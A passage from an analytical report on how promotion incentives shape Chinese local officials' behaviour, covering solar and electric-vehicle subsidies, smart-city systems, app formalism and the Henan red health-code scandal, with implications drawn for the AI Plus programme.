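| Prefectures adopting a typical new local policy within three years | About 5 | About 5 |
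| Share of central policies in a prefecture's portfolio | About 30% | 42% by 2020 |
| Likelihood of promotion with an innovation score one standard deviation higher | 8.2% higher | No clear difference |
| Likelihood of promotion with a compliance score one standard deviation higher | No clear difference | 7.8% higher |

The link between adopting central policy early and winning promotion held when Luo and colleagues controlled for local growth and for leaders' age, education and rank, so faster growth or youth alone does not explain it. But the link is still a correlation. An official with a powerful patron may hear of central plans sooner, adopt them earlier and be promoted because of the patron.

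The timing in the table is also approximate. Each yearly estimate pools leaders who left office within a five-year window, so the estimates around 2013 mix leaders from both periods. Innovation is harder to measure for recent years because a policy takes more than five years on average to reach half of its eventual adopters, and some later policies had little time to spread.

Other evidence supports the view that the change came from the top. Xi Jinping set up central leading groups in different fields at different times. These committees could push a policy agenda past the ordinary ministries. Luo and colleagues examined six of them and found that policymaking in a field generally became more centralised after its group appeared. Local documents also came to resemble central ones about twice as closely as before, even when the comparison excluded slogans and covered only substance.

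Centralisation had an economic cost. Luo and colleagues judged whether an industry suited a prefecture by existing suppliers and by investment in the industry over the previous ten years. On these measures, the industries that prefectures promoted under central policies were 18% to 22% less suitable than those they chose without central involvement. In wind power, for instance, local governments first built in the windy north-west, but central directives after 2013 pushed turbines into Hunan and Hubei, which had weak winds and too few transmission lines. Luo and colleagues roughly estimated the yearly loss from poorly matched policies at 580 billion yuan of industrial output, against a gain of 121 billion from weaker rivalry.

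These figures cover output, exports and patents. The study has no measure of accidents or other harm, so it cannot show whether the early adopters were careless. Its data also end too early to capture any effect of AI Plus or of the party's 2026 campaign against vanity projects.

### How party secretaries spend their time

In *Strategic Choices of Local Politicians in China*, Miao, Ru and Zeng studied how city party secretaries divide their time. They used a language model to extract 4.9 million of the secretaries' actions between 2006 and 2020 from local party newspapers, which have to report leaders' schedules. They sorted these actions into economic activities such as visiting firms, welfare activities such as visiting nursing homes, and political activities. Political activities are mainly meetings, where typically 50 to 200 people listen to a scripted speech about the party's ideology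 or a superior's instructions.

Political activities took up about 14% of the secretaries' time, and over 20% for some. All three kinds of activity predicted promotion, political activities most strongly. Prompt attention to the province's work plan helped most in the year a term was due to end, while study sessions on central directives helped over a longer period. Secretaries seem to have timed their activities accordingly. They carried out 0.7% more political activities in their last year than in their first, and 3.8% more economic activities in their first year than in their last. Miao and colleagues suggest that investment takes years to show results, whereas a display of loyalty can influence a decision that is only months away.

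The shifts are so small that they hardly change how anyone governs. The secretary's office also reviews the newspaper before publication, so the data reflect what secretaries wanted people to see. If secretaries already headed for promotion get more coverage, their reported activity would predict promotion without causing it.

Even so, the study points to an easy way to appear to advance AI. A mayor can hold a large conference on AI Plus within weeks of the central document, long before any hospital or office has installed an agent. Early announcements may therefore exaggerate how fast AI is spreading.

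### Caution after the anti-corruption campaign

The anti-corruption campaign that began in 2012 gave officials a new reason to fear blame. Its effect is clearest in land sales, where officials became more careful about giving favours that inspectors could trace. In 2019 Chen and Kung reported that local governments had sold land cheaply to firms tied to relatives of Politburo members, and that provincial party secretaries who gave these discounts were more likely to win promotion. Manso (2026), in *Are Princelings Truly Busted*, removed apparent duplicates, which made up almost a third of the land records behind this study, and still found a discount. Before the campaign, these firms paid about 60% less than buyers of nearby plots. The discount was about 14 percentage points smaller afterwards, and it shrank further where central inspections took place.

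Fear of investigation does not easily explain the decline in local innovation. Luo and colleagues found that neither innovation nor compliance was associated with corruption investigations, before or after 2013. Innovative officials may still have felt exposed, but investigators do not appear to have singled them out. Wiebe found no sign that the anti-corruption crackdown had changed how much growth counted toward a prefecture leader's promotion.

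Caution and ambition can also lead to the same behaviour. An official who fears blame may copy a central document closely so that, if the project fails, they can say Beijing asked for it. An ambitious official may copy the same document to look loyal. The closer match between local and central texts after 2013 fits both motives, so we cannot use it to measure how frightened officials had become.

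For AI, both motives favour quick adoption of whatever Beijing has endorsed. They may also discourage local safeguards. Suppose a city decides to require human approval before an AI agent can change a resident's benefit record, though no central rule requires it. Locally invented policies stopped earning promotions after 2013, and the mayor would have to answer for any delay this one caused. The mayor would have much more reason to enforce the same requirement if it came from the central government.

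### Why a weak link can still drive behaviour

What officials have reason to pursue if they want promotion depends on their level. For provincial leaders, the evidence that connections help is stronger than the evidence that economic growth does, though growth may help those who already have connections. At least until 2020, prefecture leaders had good reason to carry out central policy early. County leaders have more reason to pursue growth, but the evidence for them is weaker than for the higher levels.

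Officials may compete for promotion on performance even if performance has little effect on whom their superiors promote. Miao and colleagues note that superiors rarely disclose their assessments of local leaders, so officials have to guess what will impress them. A mayor can learn from a published scorecard how to earn points, but not how much the points will matter when a post falls vacant. When Xi inspected the environment along the Yellow River in one city, two other provinces on the river quickly held their own environmental meetings.

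Guessing in this way can be rational. Suppose promotion is worth 10 units to a mayor, who thinks there is a one-in-four chance that superiors care about early use of AI. If they do care, being early raises the chance of promotion by 8 percentage points. The expected gain is 0.25 × 0.08 × 10, or 0.2 units, so an announcement is worth making if it takes effort equivalent to 0.1 units. Careful testing of the system might take much more effort without impressing anyone.

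Officials seem to respond to promotion incentives. *Bureaucrat promotion land expropriation and economic performance* (2021) links stronger incentives to more construction and land expropriation. Officials can respond strongly even if most of those who make the effort are never promoted.

Competition for promotion can also be hard to detect in the data when it leads every official to do the same thing. If ten mayors in a province all adopt an AI programme and one is promoted, adoption will show no relationship with promotion, because the other nine adopted it too. Refusing might have ended a mayor's chances, but researchers can't test this if nobody refused.

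## What did local competition do to solar power and electric vehicles?

Chinese cities have competed over solar panels and electric vehicles for about twenty years, long enough to see the results. Both industries went through roughly the same stages: the central government named the industry a priority, cities offered companies money and land, factories could make more than customers would buy, and local governments then rescued some companies and let others fail. China ended up leading the world in both industries, but some factories dumped toxic waste, and some companies claimed subsidies for vehicles they had not built.

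### Wuxi and Xinyu back their solar companies

The central government designated solar power a strategic industry in its plan for 2001 to 2005 (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, *Ray of Hope?*, 2025). But Chinese factories at first exported nearly everything they made, helped by Germany's generous payments for solar electricity.

In 2001 Shi Zhengrong, an engineer trained in Australia, founded Suntech in Wuxi, a manufacturing city in Jiangsu. The city government got local state-owned companies to invest about $6 million. Suntech listed in New York in 2005 and within a few years was the world's largest solar panel maker. The government of Xinyu, a steel town in the poorer province of Jiangxi, wanted a solar company too. In 2005 it helped an entrepreneur, Peng Xiaofeng, raise 200 million yuan to start LDK Solar, which employed more than 20,000 people at its peak.

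Both companies borrowed heavily to expand. Then European governments cut their solar subsidies, the United States and the European Union put tariffs on Chinese panels, and prices collapsed. Wuxi helped Suntech get an emergency bank loan in 2012, but the company defaulted on $541 million of bonds in March 2013, and its main Chinese subsidiary went into bankruptcy. A smaller solar company from the same province bought the subsidiary for 3 billion yuan and kept making panels. Xinyu went further for LDK. In July 2012 the city's legislature voted to put 500 million yuan of the company's debt into the city budget, but LDK's Chinese business still ended up in bankruptcy court.

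The central government rescued the industry as a whole by creating demand at home. In 2013 it set a guaranteed price for solar electricity and a much higher target for installing panels. It also told local authorities to restrict projects that only added factory capacity.

Yang Weize, Wuxi's party secretary during Suntech's fastest growth, moved up to lead Nanjing, the provincial capital, in 2011, two years before the company defaulted. One career is not enough evidence that Suntech earned him the promotion, but he did not have to deal with the bankruptcy as Wuxi's leader.

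### What the subsidies achieved

Banares-Sanchez and colleagues measured how this kind of support affected the cities that offered it. They read the solar regulations in a national legal database and found 78 city subsidies that stated an amount. The first dated from 2007, and by 2020 the subsidies covered 43 of China's 358 cities. Hefei, for example, offered a 12% subsidy for new production lines, while Beijing paid people who installed panels.

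Cities with promising solar companies are more likely to start subsidies, so simply comparing subsidised cities with unsubsidised ones would mislead. The economists instead grouped the subsidised cities by the year their subsidies began. They compared each group with cities that never offered a subsidy, weighting those cities so that both groups had followed the same path before the subsidy began. They attributed later differences to the subsidy.

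Solar companies in the subsidised cities filed 64% more patents, which for an average city meant about 21 a year instead of 13. The number of solar companies rose by about a fifth and their revenue by roughly 371 million yuan a year. These gains lasted at least 13 years. Patents weighted by later citations also rose, so companies were not just filing worthless ones to please officials.

The effects depended on the kind of subsidy. Payments for production more than doubled patenting, partly because companies learned to make panels more cheaply as they made more. Payments for installing panels reduced air pollution but had no clear effect on local manufacturers. Many cities also issued solar policies that offered encouragement or information but no money, and these had no effect on anything the study measured. That is a reason to doubt that a mayor's conference on AI does much by itself.

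A city can also gain by luring a factory from its neighbour, which does nothing for the country. To allow for this, Banares-Sanchez and colleagues modelled how all the cities trade, compete and learn from one another, and simulated what would have happened without subsidies. They concluded that the subsidies accounted for 45% of the growth in solar innovation, 38% of the growth in revenue and half of the fall in panel prices. Each dollar of subsidy brought Chinese residents $1.65 in benefits, or about twice that if we include lower carbon emissions. These national figures are less certain than the city comparisons because they depend on the model's assumptions about how companies compete and how knowledge spreads.

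### Waste in Henan and a protest in Haining

Most solar panels start as polysilicon, a highly purified form of silicon. Making one tonne produces at least four tonnes of silicon tetrachloride, a toxic liquid that gives off acid when it touches moisture. A factory can recycle the liquid, but the equipment costs money and takes time to get working.

In March 2008 Ariana Eunjung Cha reported in The Washington Post that trucks from a polysilicon plant near Luoyang, in Henan, had been dumping this waste beside a village's cornfields and primary school almost every day for nine months. The plant, Luoyang Zhonggui, supplied Suntech. A company official denied dumping large amounts near homes. An industry consultant told Cha that a polysilicon factory normally takes two years to get running properly, and that many Chinese companies were trying to do it in half that time or less. The head of a solar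 research firm said that polysilicon was so scarce that the government was willing to overlook the problem for the time being. Central rules did not require plants to recover at least 98.5% of the liquid until 2011.

Officials in Haining, a city in Zhejiang, did notice pollution from a factory owned by the panel maker JinkoSolar. The city's environmental bureau later said that the factory's waste disposal had failed tests since April 2011 and that the bureau had warned the company. Production continued. In late August, rain washed badly stored waste containing fluoride into a stream and killed large numbers of fish. About 500 villagers protested at the factory for several days in September, and some overturned vehicles and broke into the site. The city then halted production, fined the company 470,000 yuan and ordered a clean-up. Police detained more than 20 protesters. The factory reopened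 in October.

Haining's inspectors had found the problem five months before the protest, so better detection alone would not have helped. The city had the power to stop the factory but used it only after residents protested. Neither case shows that an official tolerated pollution to win promotion. Haining also had jobs and tax revenue to protect, and in Henan the polysilicon shortage made every month of delay expensive for the company.

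### A second solar glut

Solar companies expanded rapidly again after 2020, when China promised to become carbon neutral by 2060. By late 2023 the new factories were producing more than customers wanted, and prices fell at every stage from polysilicon to finished panels, according to *资金博弈光伏周期底部，三季度主产业链亏损逾300亿* (Wei, 2026).

In the first nine months of 2026, 22 listed companies in the main solar production chain lost a combined 31.4 billion yuan, and only three made a profit. China installed 111 gigawatts of panels in those months, less than half as much as a year earlier. By the end of October the industry had 587,000 tonnes of unsold polysilicon, more than six months' supply at the rate Wei reports for November. The industry association expected polysilicon plants to run at only about 35% of capacity that month, as Lu (2026) reports in *光伏六巨头前三季度亏损250亿元*.

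The solar industry shows some signs of recovery. Most of the largest companies lost less in the third quarter than in the second, and third-quarter installations were 38% higher than a year earlier. Makers of inverters and other equipment have done much better than panel makers, so the 99 listed solar companies together lost only about 1 billion yuan. Still, the figure of $1.65 in benefits per dollar leaves out this glut because its data end in 2020.

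### What drove the solar boom?

Export demand explains much of the timing of the solar industry's growth and slump. The industry was already growing before any city subsidy appeared in the records, and it slumped when foreign customers bought less. Central support for installation then helped it recover after 2013. The jobs and tax revenue Xinyu would have lost if LDK had collapsed are enough to explain why the city took on the company's debt, whether or not its leaders hoped for promotion.

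The evidence on promotion is indirect. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues cite earlier research on growth and careers to help explain why local leaders competed so fiercely, but they do not test whether ambitious mayors gave larger subsidies. By 2020 only 12% of cities had adopted a solar subsidy, fewer than we would expect if every mayor felt obliged to offer one. The true share is probably higher, since the count omits cheap land and other unpublished favours.

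Competition for promotion may have affected how cities supported these industries more than whether they did, since leaders serving short terms would prefer a large factory now to a smaller one that could survive a slump. But a city desperate for revenue might make the same choice.

### Protecting the home car brand

Carmaking has a longer history of rivalry between local governments. In 1999 Shanghai charged at least 20,000 yuan for a licence plate on a local car and 98,000 yuan for a plate on a car from elsewhere. Hubei, home to a rival carmaker, retaliated with an extra 70,000 yuan charge on Shanghai's best-known model. *Local Protectionism, Market Structure, and Social Welfare* (Barwick, Cao and Li, 2021) recounts this dispute and lists more than 100 examples of local favouritism, including cash for buyers, exemption from tolls and rules requiring taxis to be local models. Such discrimination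 has been illegal since 1993.

Barwick and colleagues tested whether local cars sell better simply because buyers prefer them or can get them repaired more easily. They compared registrations of new cars from 2009 to 2011 in neighbouring counties on either side of provincial borders, where incomes, dealers and transport costs are similar. State-owned brands and joint ventures with foreign companies still sold far better on their home side. Private brands did not, although a preference for local cars should have helped them too.

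The advantage was equivalent to a 31% discount on state-owned brands and an 18% discount on joint ventures. It more than tripled home sales of the state-owned brands and raised those of the joint ventures by 61%. Consumers lost about 21.9 billion yuan over the three years, mainly because they bought cars that suited them less well. After counting company profits and tax revenue, the country's net loss was 8.4 billion yuan. These estimates may be too high because the method counts any otherwise unexplained home advantage as protection.

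Each province did better by protecting its own carmaker, whatever the others did, but as a group they did worse when all of them did so. Barwick and colleagues list promotion as one cause of this protection, along with tax revenue and the personal benefits that officials get from local state companies. Profits and tax revenue alone are enough to produce this outcome.

Fang and colleagues tested whether competition for promotion contributes to the bias against rival cities. They compared neighbouring cities in the same province, whose mayors compete for the same posts, with neighbouring cities on either side of a provincial border, whose mayors do not. Within a province, when the mayors' chances of promotion were one standard deviation further apart, cities gave 3% more contracts to firms from the neighbouring city, and firms invested 10% more across the city boundary. This pattern disappeared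 across provincial borders. The study covers government contracts and investment in general rather than cars. It is good evidence that competition for promotion adds to protectionism, though the effect looks modest compared with the advantage that state-owned brands had at home.

### Electric vehicles: public money and false claims

In 2009 the central government began a programme to put electric vehicles on the road in selected cities, and it subsidised new ones until the end of 2022. Scott Kennedy, in *The Chinese EV Dilemma* (2024), estimates that government support totalled about $231 billion between 2009 and 2023, mostly through tax exemptions and rebates for buyers. The estimate leaves out much of what local governments gave, such as cheap land, but it shows that central policy would have created a large market even without competition between mayors.

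Cities added their own subsidies and often designed them to favour their own companies. Harbin, in the north-east, offered up to 60% for locally made electric vehicles in 2015. Beijing subsidised only fully electric cars, which suited its state carmaker and excluded the plug-in hybrids that BYD, a private company from Shenzhen, was then selling.

The central subsidy for a large electric bus could reach several hundred thousand yuan, and companies soon found ways to collect it without delivering a bus. In 2016 the Ministry of Finance checked 90 manufacturers and named five that had wrongly claimed a total of about 1 billion yuan. Suzhou King Long accounted for just over half. It had claimed subsidies for 1,683 vehicles that it had registered but not finished by the end of 2015. Gemsea, also in Suzhou, had faked the production and sale of more than 1,100 vehicles and improperly obtained registration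 papers for them.

The companies had the clearest motive, since they received the money. But local governments registered the vehicles, and the frauds depended on local offices approving papers for buses that were unfinished or did not exist. The ministry's findings don't show that anyone approved them to help a mayor's career. The central government had paid for registered vehicles, and later required evidence that commercial vehicles had been driven a minimum distance. A subsidy for AI agents has the same weakness if a company can claim it by showing that it installed an agent, whether or not anyone uses it.

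### Hefei's bet and the cities that lost

By early 2020 NIO, a maker of expensive electric cars, was close to running out of money. Hefei, the capital of Anhui province, led a group of state investors that agreed to put 7 billion yuan into NIO's main Chinese business in exchange for about 24% of it and a commitment to move its headquarters to the city. NIO's share price rose sharply within months. In early 2021 the company paid 5.5 billion yuan to buy back 3.3% of the business from some of these investors, so the group recovered most of the money it had put in and kept most of its stake.

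Hefei became famous for investing like a venture capital fund, and other cities studied its methods. Its success with NIO was helped by the carmaking experience of JAC, a local state-owned company that assembled NIO's cars, and by timing, since the city invested just before a worldwide boom in electric-car shares. NIO continued to lose billions of yuan a year. The deal would have appealed even to a mayor with no prospect of promotion, because it brought Hefei a profit, new suppliers and more jobs.

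Other cities chose less well. In Jiangsu alone, Nanjing backed Byton, which showed prototypes but stopped work in 2020 without ever selling its car in volume. A state company in Rugao, a much smaller city, invested in a venture with the American sports-car brand Saleen, and the venture collapsed the same year. Yancheng hosted HiPhi, a luxury brand that halted production in 2024. Rivalry between mayors would explain why three cities in one province entered the same industry, but so would a shared desire for factories and tax revenue.

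Company failures have also affected car owners. After WM Motor, a start-up with a factory in Wenzhou, ran into financial trouble in 2023, owners reported losing access to the phone app that controlled their cars. Repairs and spare parts also became harder to get. A city that installs software from a subsidised start-up takes the same risk, because the software will still need updates and security fixes if the company fails.

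### The car glut in 2026

Chinese car factories ran at 66.2% of capacity in the third quarter of 2026, down from 73.3% a year earlier, the steepest fall among the major industries, according to *China Industrial Capacity Usage at Over 2-Year Low* (Ferrer, 2026). The figure includes factories for petrol cars, which electric cars are displacing, so it doesn't measure surplus electric-car capacity directly. Individual companies can be doing far worse. Skyworth said in 2021 that its main electric-vehicle plant could make 100,000 vehicles a year. It sold 660 in China in the first nine months of 2026, according to *China's Car Industry Is Wowing the World—but Crashing at Home* (Hindustan Times, 2026), which also reports that the closures the industry needs have not yet begun.

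The profit margin of China's auto industry was 3.3% for the first nine months, and September's 1.4% was the lowest for any month on record. The head of the China Passenger Car Association, quoted in Yicai Global's *Profits Still Under Pressure in China’s Auto Industry Amid Price Wars* (2026), sees the price war as the root cause. Rising costs seem to matter too. By his own figures, revenue per vehicle rose 5.8% while costs rose 7%, which is hard to explain by price cuts alone.

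Sources also disagree about whether the price war is ending. Shu (2026), in *China's auto supply chain shifts from price wars to value competition*, argues that regulators are cooling it by discouraging extreme discounts, which gives parts suppliers some relief. But demand remains weak. Gasgoo's *November Auto Market Retail Sales Fall 25%, Tesla First to Extend Incentives* (2026) reports a sharp drop in retail sales in a month when dealers usually hope for a year-end rush.

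Central subsidies built much of the electric-car market, and companies started the price war themselves. Local governments also played a part by backing new entrants and keeping weak companies in business. Protecting jobs and revenue is reason enough to do both. Leaders who want promotion have another reason to open a plant during their own term and leave any closure to a successor, but no study discussed here measures how much capacity this incentive added.

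### The case for the competition

A glut hurts manufacturers but benefits their customers. The world price of solar panels fell by 91% between 2004 and 2019, while installed solar capacity worldwide grew 173-fold. If Banares-Sanchez and colleagues are right that Chinese city subsidies caused half of the fall in price, these mayors did more for clean energy than most national governments. The glut in electric vehicles has given Chinese drivers a wide choice of cheap cars. Chinese manufacturers now hold 61% of the world market for new-energy vehicles, which include plug-in hybrids, according to CKGSB Knowledge's *Price wars and survival* (2026).

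Nobody in 2001 could have known which solar company would succeed. Because dozens of cities backed companies separately, China did not have to rely on one ministry to choose correctly. Some of what a company had built also survived its bankruptcy. Suntech's factory went to a new owner, its engineers could work for competitors, and other companies learned from its methods. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues found signs of such learning: a solar company produced more when other solar companies in its city or province had been innovating.

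Central planning may not have placed the factories any better. Luo and colleagues found that industries promoted by the central government suited local conditions less well than those that cities chose for themselves, so local rivalry does not explain every badly placed factory.

One objection is that low prices drove out better technology. Hart (2020), in *The Impact of China's Production Surge on Innovation*, argues that subsidised Chinese competition ruined solar manufacturers elsewhere, including some working on alternatives to the standard panel. The loss is hard to estimate because we cannot know which of their designs would have worked. Barwick and colleagues' results also suggest that competition between cities helps car buyers when cities try to build better carmakers, but not when they shut out one another's cars.

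The defence works best for harms and benefits that customers can see. Foreign buyers could test panels and reject bad ones, which pushed Chinese manufacturers to improve. The villagers in Henan and Haining were not buying panels, and falling prices did nothing to protect them. Neither the $1.65 estimate nor the higher figure, which adds the value of lower carbon emissions, includes the poisoned fields and dead fish. An AI agent could likewise harm people who did not choose it, such as residents whose records it leaks, and competition between suppliers would give them little protection.

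### Xi's question and the central response

At a national conference on cities in July 2025, Xi Jinping complained that local governments proposed the same few projects every time: AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" he asked. He also said that superiors should judge officials on the debts they ran up as well as on growth and big projects. The People's Daily put his question on its front page, and Bloomberg Law reported it in *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025).

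The central government already had a rule against some of the behaviour he described. Since August 2024, fair competition regulations have restricted local tax breaks and subsidies for chosen companies unless national law or the State Council allows them. Later in July 2025, the Politburo called for controlling excess capacity and for local governments to attract investment in a more orderly way. When the State Council launched AI Plus in August 2025, a planning official promised to prevent cities from all rushing into AI at once.

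Measures in 2026 have mostly targeted companies. In August, eight large polysilicon producers pledged not to sell below a cost benchmark (Zhang, 2026, *Eight major polysilicon producers in China pledge to avoid below-cost sales*). In September, the central government announced solar standards on energy use and cost accounting, which Caixin Global's *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry* (2026) describes as a turn from expanding capacity to disciplining the market. Companies expect the energy standards to force out inefficient factories from January 2027. The same month, three regulators told carmakers to avoid sharp price swings and manage legal risks as they expand abroad (Yu, 2026, *Beijing Tells Carmakers to Curb Price Wars, Strengthen Overseas Compliance*).

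A minimum price may even keep surplus factories open longer, because weak companies lose less on each sale. The energy standards are more likely to close factories, if local officials enforce them against companies that provide local jobs and tax revenue.

These measures do little to change what a mayor gains by attracting another company. The party's 2026 campaign against vanity projects addresses this incentive more directly, and officials can now point to Xi's question if they want to stay out of a fashionable industry. But AI Plus encourages every region to use AI, even if Beijing would prefer fewer of them to build AI industries. A mayor can satisfy both instructions by buying AI systems from another city, although that would send the contract, the jobs and perhaps some of the credit to a rival.

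## What happened when cities competed to become smart cities?

Smart-city software uses cameras, sensors and shared data to run traffic, policing and public services. Local governments bought it for their own use, so there were no outside customers to turn down a bad product, as there were for solar panels and electric cars. The same officials chose the supplier, paid with public money and reported the results. They could show visitors a control room with a wall of screens as soon as it opened, but it might take years to find out whether residents were any better off. The same conditions apply to AI agents in government offices, so the smart-city campaign is their closest precedent.

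### From pilot lists to city brains

The central government launched its smart-city pilots in 2012 and chose more than 290 places in three batches, according to *Research on the Impact of Innovative City and Smart City Construction* (2023). Many other places started smart-city projects without being chosen. *Urban management in authoritarian China*, by Lin and Wang, cites a technology company's figure of nearly 500 cities with smart-city technology. That is more than the number of prefectures, so smaller cities must have adopted it too.

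The best-known system is City Brain in Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang. The city launched it in April 2016 with Alibaba, the internet company based there. The software combined video from road cameras with the GPS positions of cars and buses, worked out how traffic was flowing and adjusted the traffic lights to match. By 2020 the city was using it in 11 areas, including health care. Xi Jinping visited its operations centre that March and praised it. By then, other cities were building similar systems.

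A city brain needs data from every department, and departments are often reluctant to share. Lin and Wang report that Hangzhou pushed them to do so by counting how much data each of its 101 departments and localities uploaded and using the figures in officials' annual appraisals. The mayor would severely criticise the head of any unit that uploaded too little, which hurt that person's chances of promotion. This gave officials a reason to upload a lot of data, whether or not anyone needed it. The Hangzhou government's *Hangzhou City Brain makes life easier* (2020) gives the 120 million pieces of data that the system handled each day as part of its evidence of progress, but that figure doesn't show how much of the data was useful.

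### What the systems achieved

City Brain probably sped up some traffic. In an early trial it controlled the lights at 128 junctions, and the average speed on those roads rose by 15.3% over a year, according to Kazinform's *AI-driven technology reshaping city traffic in China*. Guo and Leong, in *Optimizing Urban Mobility in Hangzhou*, also found better traffic flow on the pilot roads and much faster emergency responses. But before-and-after comparisons cannot separate the software's effect from the effects of other changes, such as the new metro lines Hangzhou was opening in those years.

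Hangzhou's more famous fall in the congestion rankings is harder to interpret. CNN (2019) reported that the city had dropped from fifth to 57th among China's most congested cities, and that Alibaba credited City Brain. China Daily's *Tech-savvy Hangzhou tries out new 'City Brain'* (2018) gave the city's own figure, a drop from the top three in 2015 to 48th within a year. Neither figure measures how much faster people travelled. A city can drop dozens of places with no improvement on its own roads if traffic elsewhere gets worse.

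*The mechanism and effects of national smart city pilots in China* (Xu and Yang, 2022) compares how prefectures with and without a national pilot changed from 2004 to 2018. It concludes that the pilots cut sulphur dioxide pollution by 13.76% and wastewater pollution by 14.36%, partly by making production cleaner and more efficient.

These are surprisingly large effects for a programme about information technology, and they held up in Xu and Yang's further tests. Still, the pilot cities may have been modernising faster anyway. Some also belonged to a separate national programme for innovative cities, and the central government began a major campaign against air pollution in 2013. The pollution figures also don't measure whether a city's software worked or whether anyone used it.

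Lin and Wang interviewed ten local officials and three scholars between 2020 and 2022 about how officials used smart city systems, mostly in Hangzhou. Officials used City Brain most actively for disease control and policing, because public order counts heavily in their appraisals, and less for welfare, schools and jobs. It did have some welfare uses. For example, it monitored the electricity use of more than 350 elderly people living alone and alerted a social worker if someone's consumption suddenly fell. Thirteen interviews are too few to establish how officials behave across China, but the pattern is consistent with officials putting more effort into the work that counts most in their appraisals.

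Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan, had also used smart-city technology for years before torrential rain hit in July 2021. Its monitoring and flood-control systems performed badly, and there were many casualties. Lin and Wang partly blame departments for not sharing information with one another, a problem smart cities were supposed to solve.

### Software that nobody used

Nanshan, a rich technology district in Shenzhen, spent 2.135 billion yuan on government information technology between January 2022 and June 2024. Nanshan District Audit Bureau's *南山区2024年度绩效审计工作报告* lists what the auditors found:

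- In seven finished systems, 80 modules had never been in use. One museum's system accounted for 37 of them, a fifth of all its modules.
- Two projects run by the health bureau contained 17 modules that duplicated one another's functions.
- Three departments had accepted systems with missing or incomplete modules.
- Five systems, four of them belonging to the police, had passed final acceptance without the required outside testing.
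- In a network meant to warn of accidents at sites that use hazardous chemicals, 60 of the 95 cameras and 18 of the 166 detectors were offline.

The chemical warning network is the most worrying item. The district could truthfully have reported that it had one, and would have received full marks on a scorecard that counted systems. However, auditors look for faults, so their findings do not represent all the district's software. The auditors also credited Nanshan's security platform with blocking almost nine million attacks on government networks.

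National auditors found that many systems were not sharing data. The National Audit Office's *国务院关于2024年度中央预算执行和其他财政收支的审计工作报告* (2025) covers data sharing in 18 provinces and cities. In six of them, 147 departments had refused proper requests for data or supplied outdated data. In five, 134 departments were not using data already available to them, and residents there still had to hand in paper documents or upload more than ten certificates for tasks such as enrolling a child in primary school. Departments that guard their own data would cause this problem even if nobody were competing for promotion.

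### Formalism at the fingertips

Once officials had launched an app, they had to show that people were using it. The party calls the result "formalism at the fingertips", with "formalism" meaning going through the motions. Lyu Dewen, a sociologist at Wuhan University quoted in China Daily, says each level of government created its own apps, and many were unnecessary or hard to use. Some departments ranked people's usage to keep the numbers up. Some apps required junior officials to upload a photo before they could start the next step of a task.

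*Anti-graft bodies target formalism* (Yang, 2024) reports that some village officials in Weishui, a town in Hubei, had five government apps and 26 work chat groups on their phones. Some of the apps required users to log in every day and set study times and points targets. Such requirements keep usage figures high even if the time spent on the app is wasted. *Fingertip Formalism* (China Media Project, 2024) describes how users of a party app for studying Xi's ideas, or their children, found ways to collect the required points without studying. Requiring every office to use an AI agent a certain number of times a week would encourage the same behaviour.

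In December 2023 the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the party body that oversees internet policy, issued opinions on preventing "formalism at the fingertips". Officials may no longer force people to download government apps, set usage quotas or use app points to rank staff. Before approving a new app, they must check whether an existing one does the same job, and they must close apps that few people use. The commission allowed one to two years to solve the worst problems and three to five years to stop them returning.

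Governments soon began closing apps. Shanghai shut its separate traffic police app in April 2024 and moved the services into a city-wide one. In November 2025 an official newspaper said governments had cleaned up or merged millions of redundant apps and work chat groups (GMT8 Press, 2025). That total is less impressive than it sounds because chat groups take seconds to delete.

The State Council introduced stricter rules in January 2026. Lin (2026), in *Government Mobile Apps Get Standardized*, explains that governments at county level and below may not, in principle, develop their own apps. Every government app must pass technical testing and have a filing number before launch, and existing apps had six months to comply. The cyberspace regulator announced the first 52 registrations on 3 March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration announced first batch of registrations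 for government mobile internet applications* (2026).

The new measures repeat the bans on daily check-ins and usage quotas, which suggests that the 2023 order did not end these practices. Filing may work better than a ban, because a junior official can check whether an app has a filing number without accusing a superior. But officials still face the pressure that produced the quotas. Ran Aobo, a researcher at Tsinghua University quoted in another China Daily article, blames superiors who set unrealistic goals and subordinates who want to please them. He proposes, among other remedies, using AI for paperwork.

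### Red codes for bank customers

The health code was a smart-city tool that gave each resident a colour on their phone according to their risk of having Covid-19. Green let them into public places and onto public transport, and red kept them out. Hangzhou developed the code with companies including Alipay, and it spread quickly. About 200 cities had adopted it by mid-March 2020.

In April 2022, four rural banks in Henan stopped online withdrawals. Fortune (2022) reported that investigators found a shareholder in all four banks had worked with bank employees to attract money illegally. Hundreds of depositors travelled to Zhengzhou to ask for their savings, and many found that their health codes had turned red, although no city in Henan had a Covid risk area at the time.

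The city's discipline authorities opened an investigation in June and published the results within a week. They found that 1,317 depositors had received red codes. Of these, 446 had arrived in Henan and scanned a code at a public place, and the other 871 were outside the province. China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* lists the five people responsible and their penalties.

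| Person | Post | Role | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng Xianbin | Head of social governance at the city's epidemic command centre | Made the decision | Dismissed from party and government posts |
| Zhang Linlin | Feng's deputy at the centre | Made the decision | Serious party warning and demotion |
| Chen Chong | Official working on public order and health codes | Carried it out | Serious demerit |
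| Zhao Yong | Official working on public order and health codes | Carried it out | Demerit |
| Yang Yaohuan | Deputy manager of Zhengzhou Big Data Development | Carried it out | Demerit |

The investigators called this a typical abuse of power and blamed the five people's weak sense of law and discipline. Lin and Wang attribute it to the appraisal system. They argue that officials feared a rush to withdraw cash and wanted to satisfy superiors who put public order first. This explanation is plausible because Feng was also a senior official on the city party's political and legal affairs commission, which deals with public order. But nobody has shown that he was seeking promotion, and fear of being blamed for a protest would have been a sufficient motive.

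Local officials had intercepted petitioners long before health codes existed. Health code software let five people obstruct more than a thousand others at once, many of them in other provinces, but the red codes backfired by setting off mass protests.

The penalties may not have solved the problem. In July some depositors' codes turned red again, and a Zhengzhou official could not explain why, according to Yicai Global's *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan’s Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again*. Legal experts quoted in Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Slam Gov’t Response to Red Health Code Saga* (2022) considered it illegal to use the codes for anything except pandemic control, but the software still allowed Feng and Zhang's staff to do so. This would have been much harder if the system had required a medical reason for every red code and recorded who entered it.

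### A police database without a password

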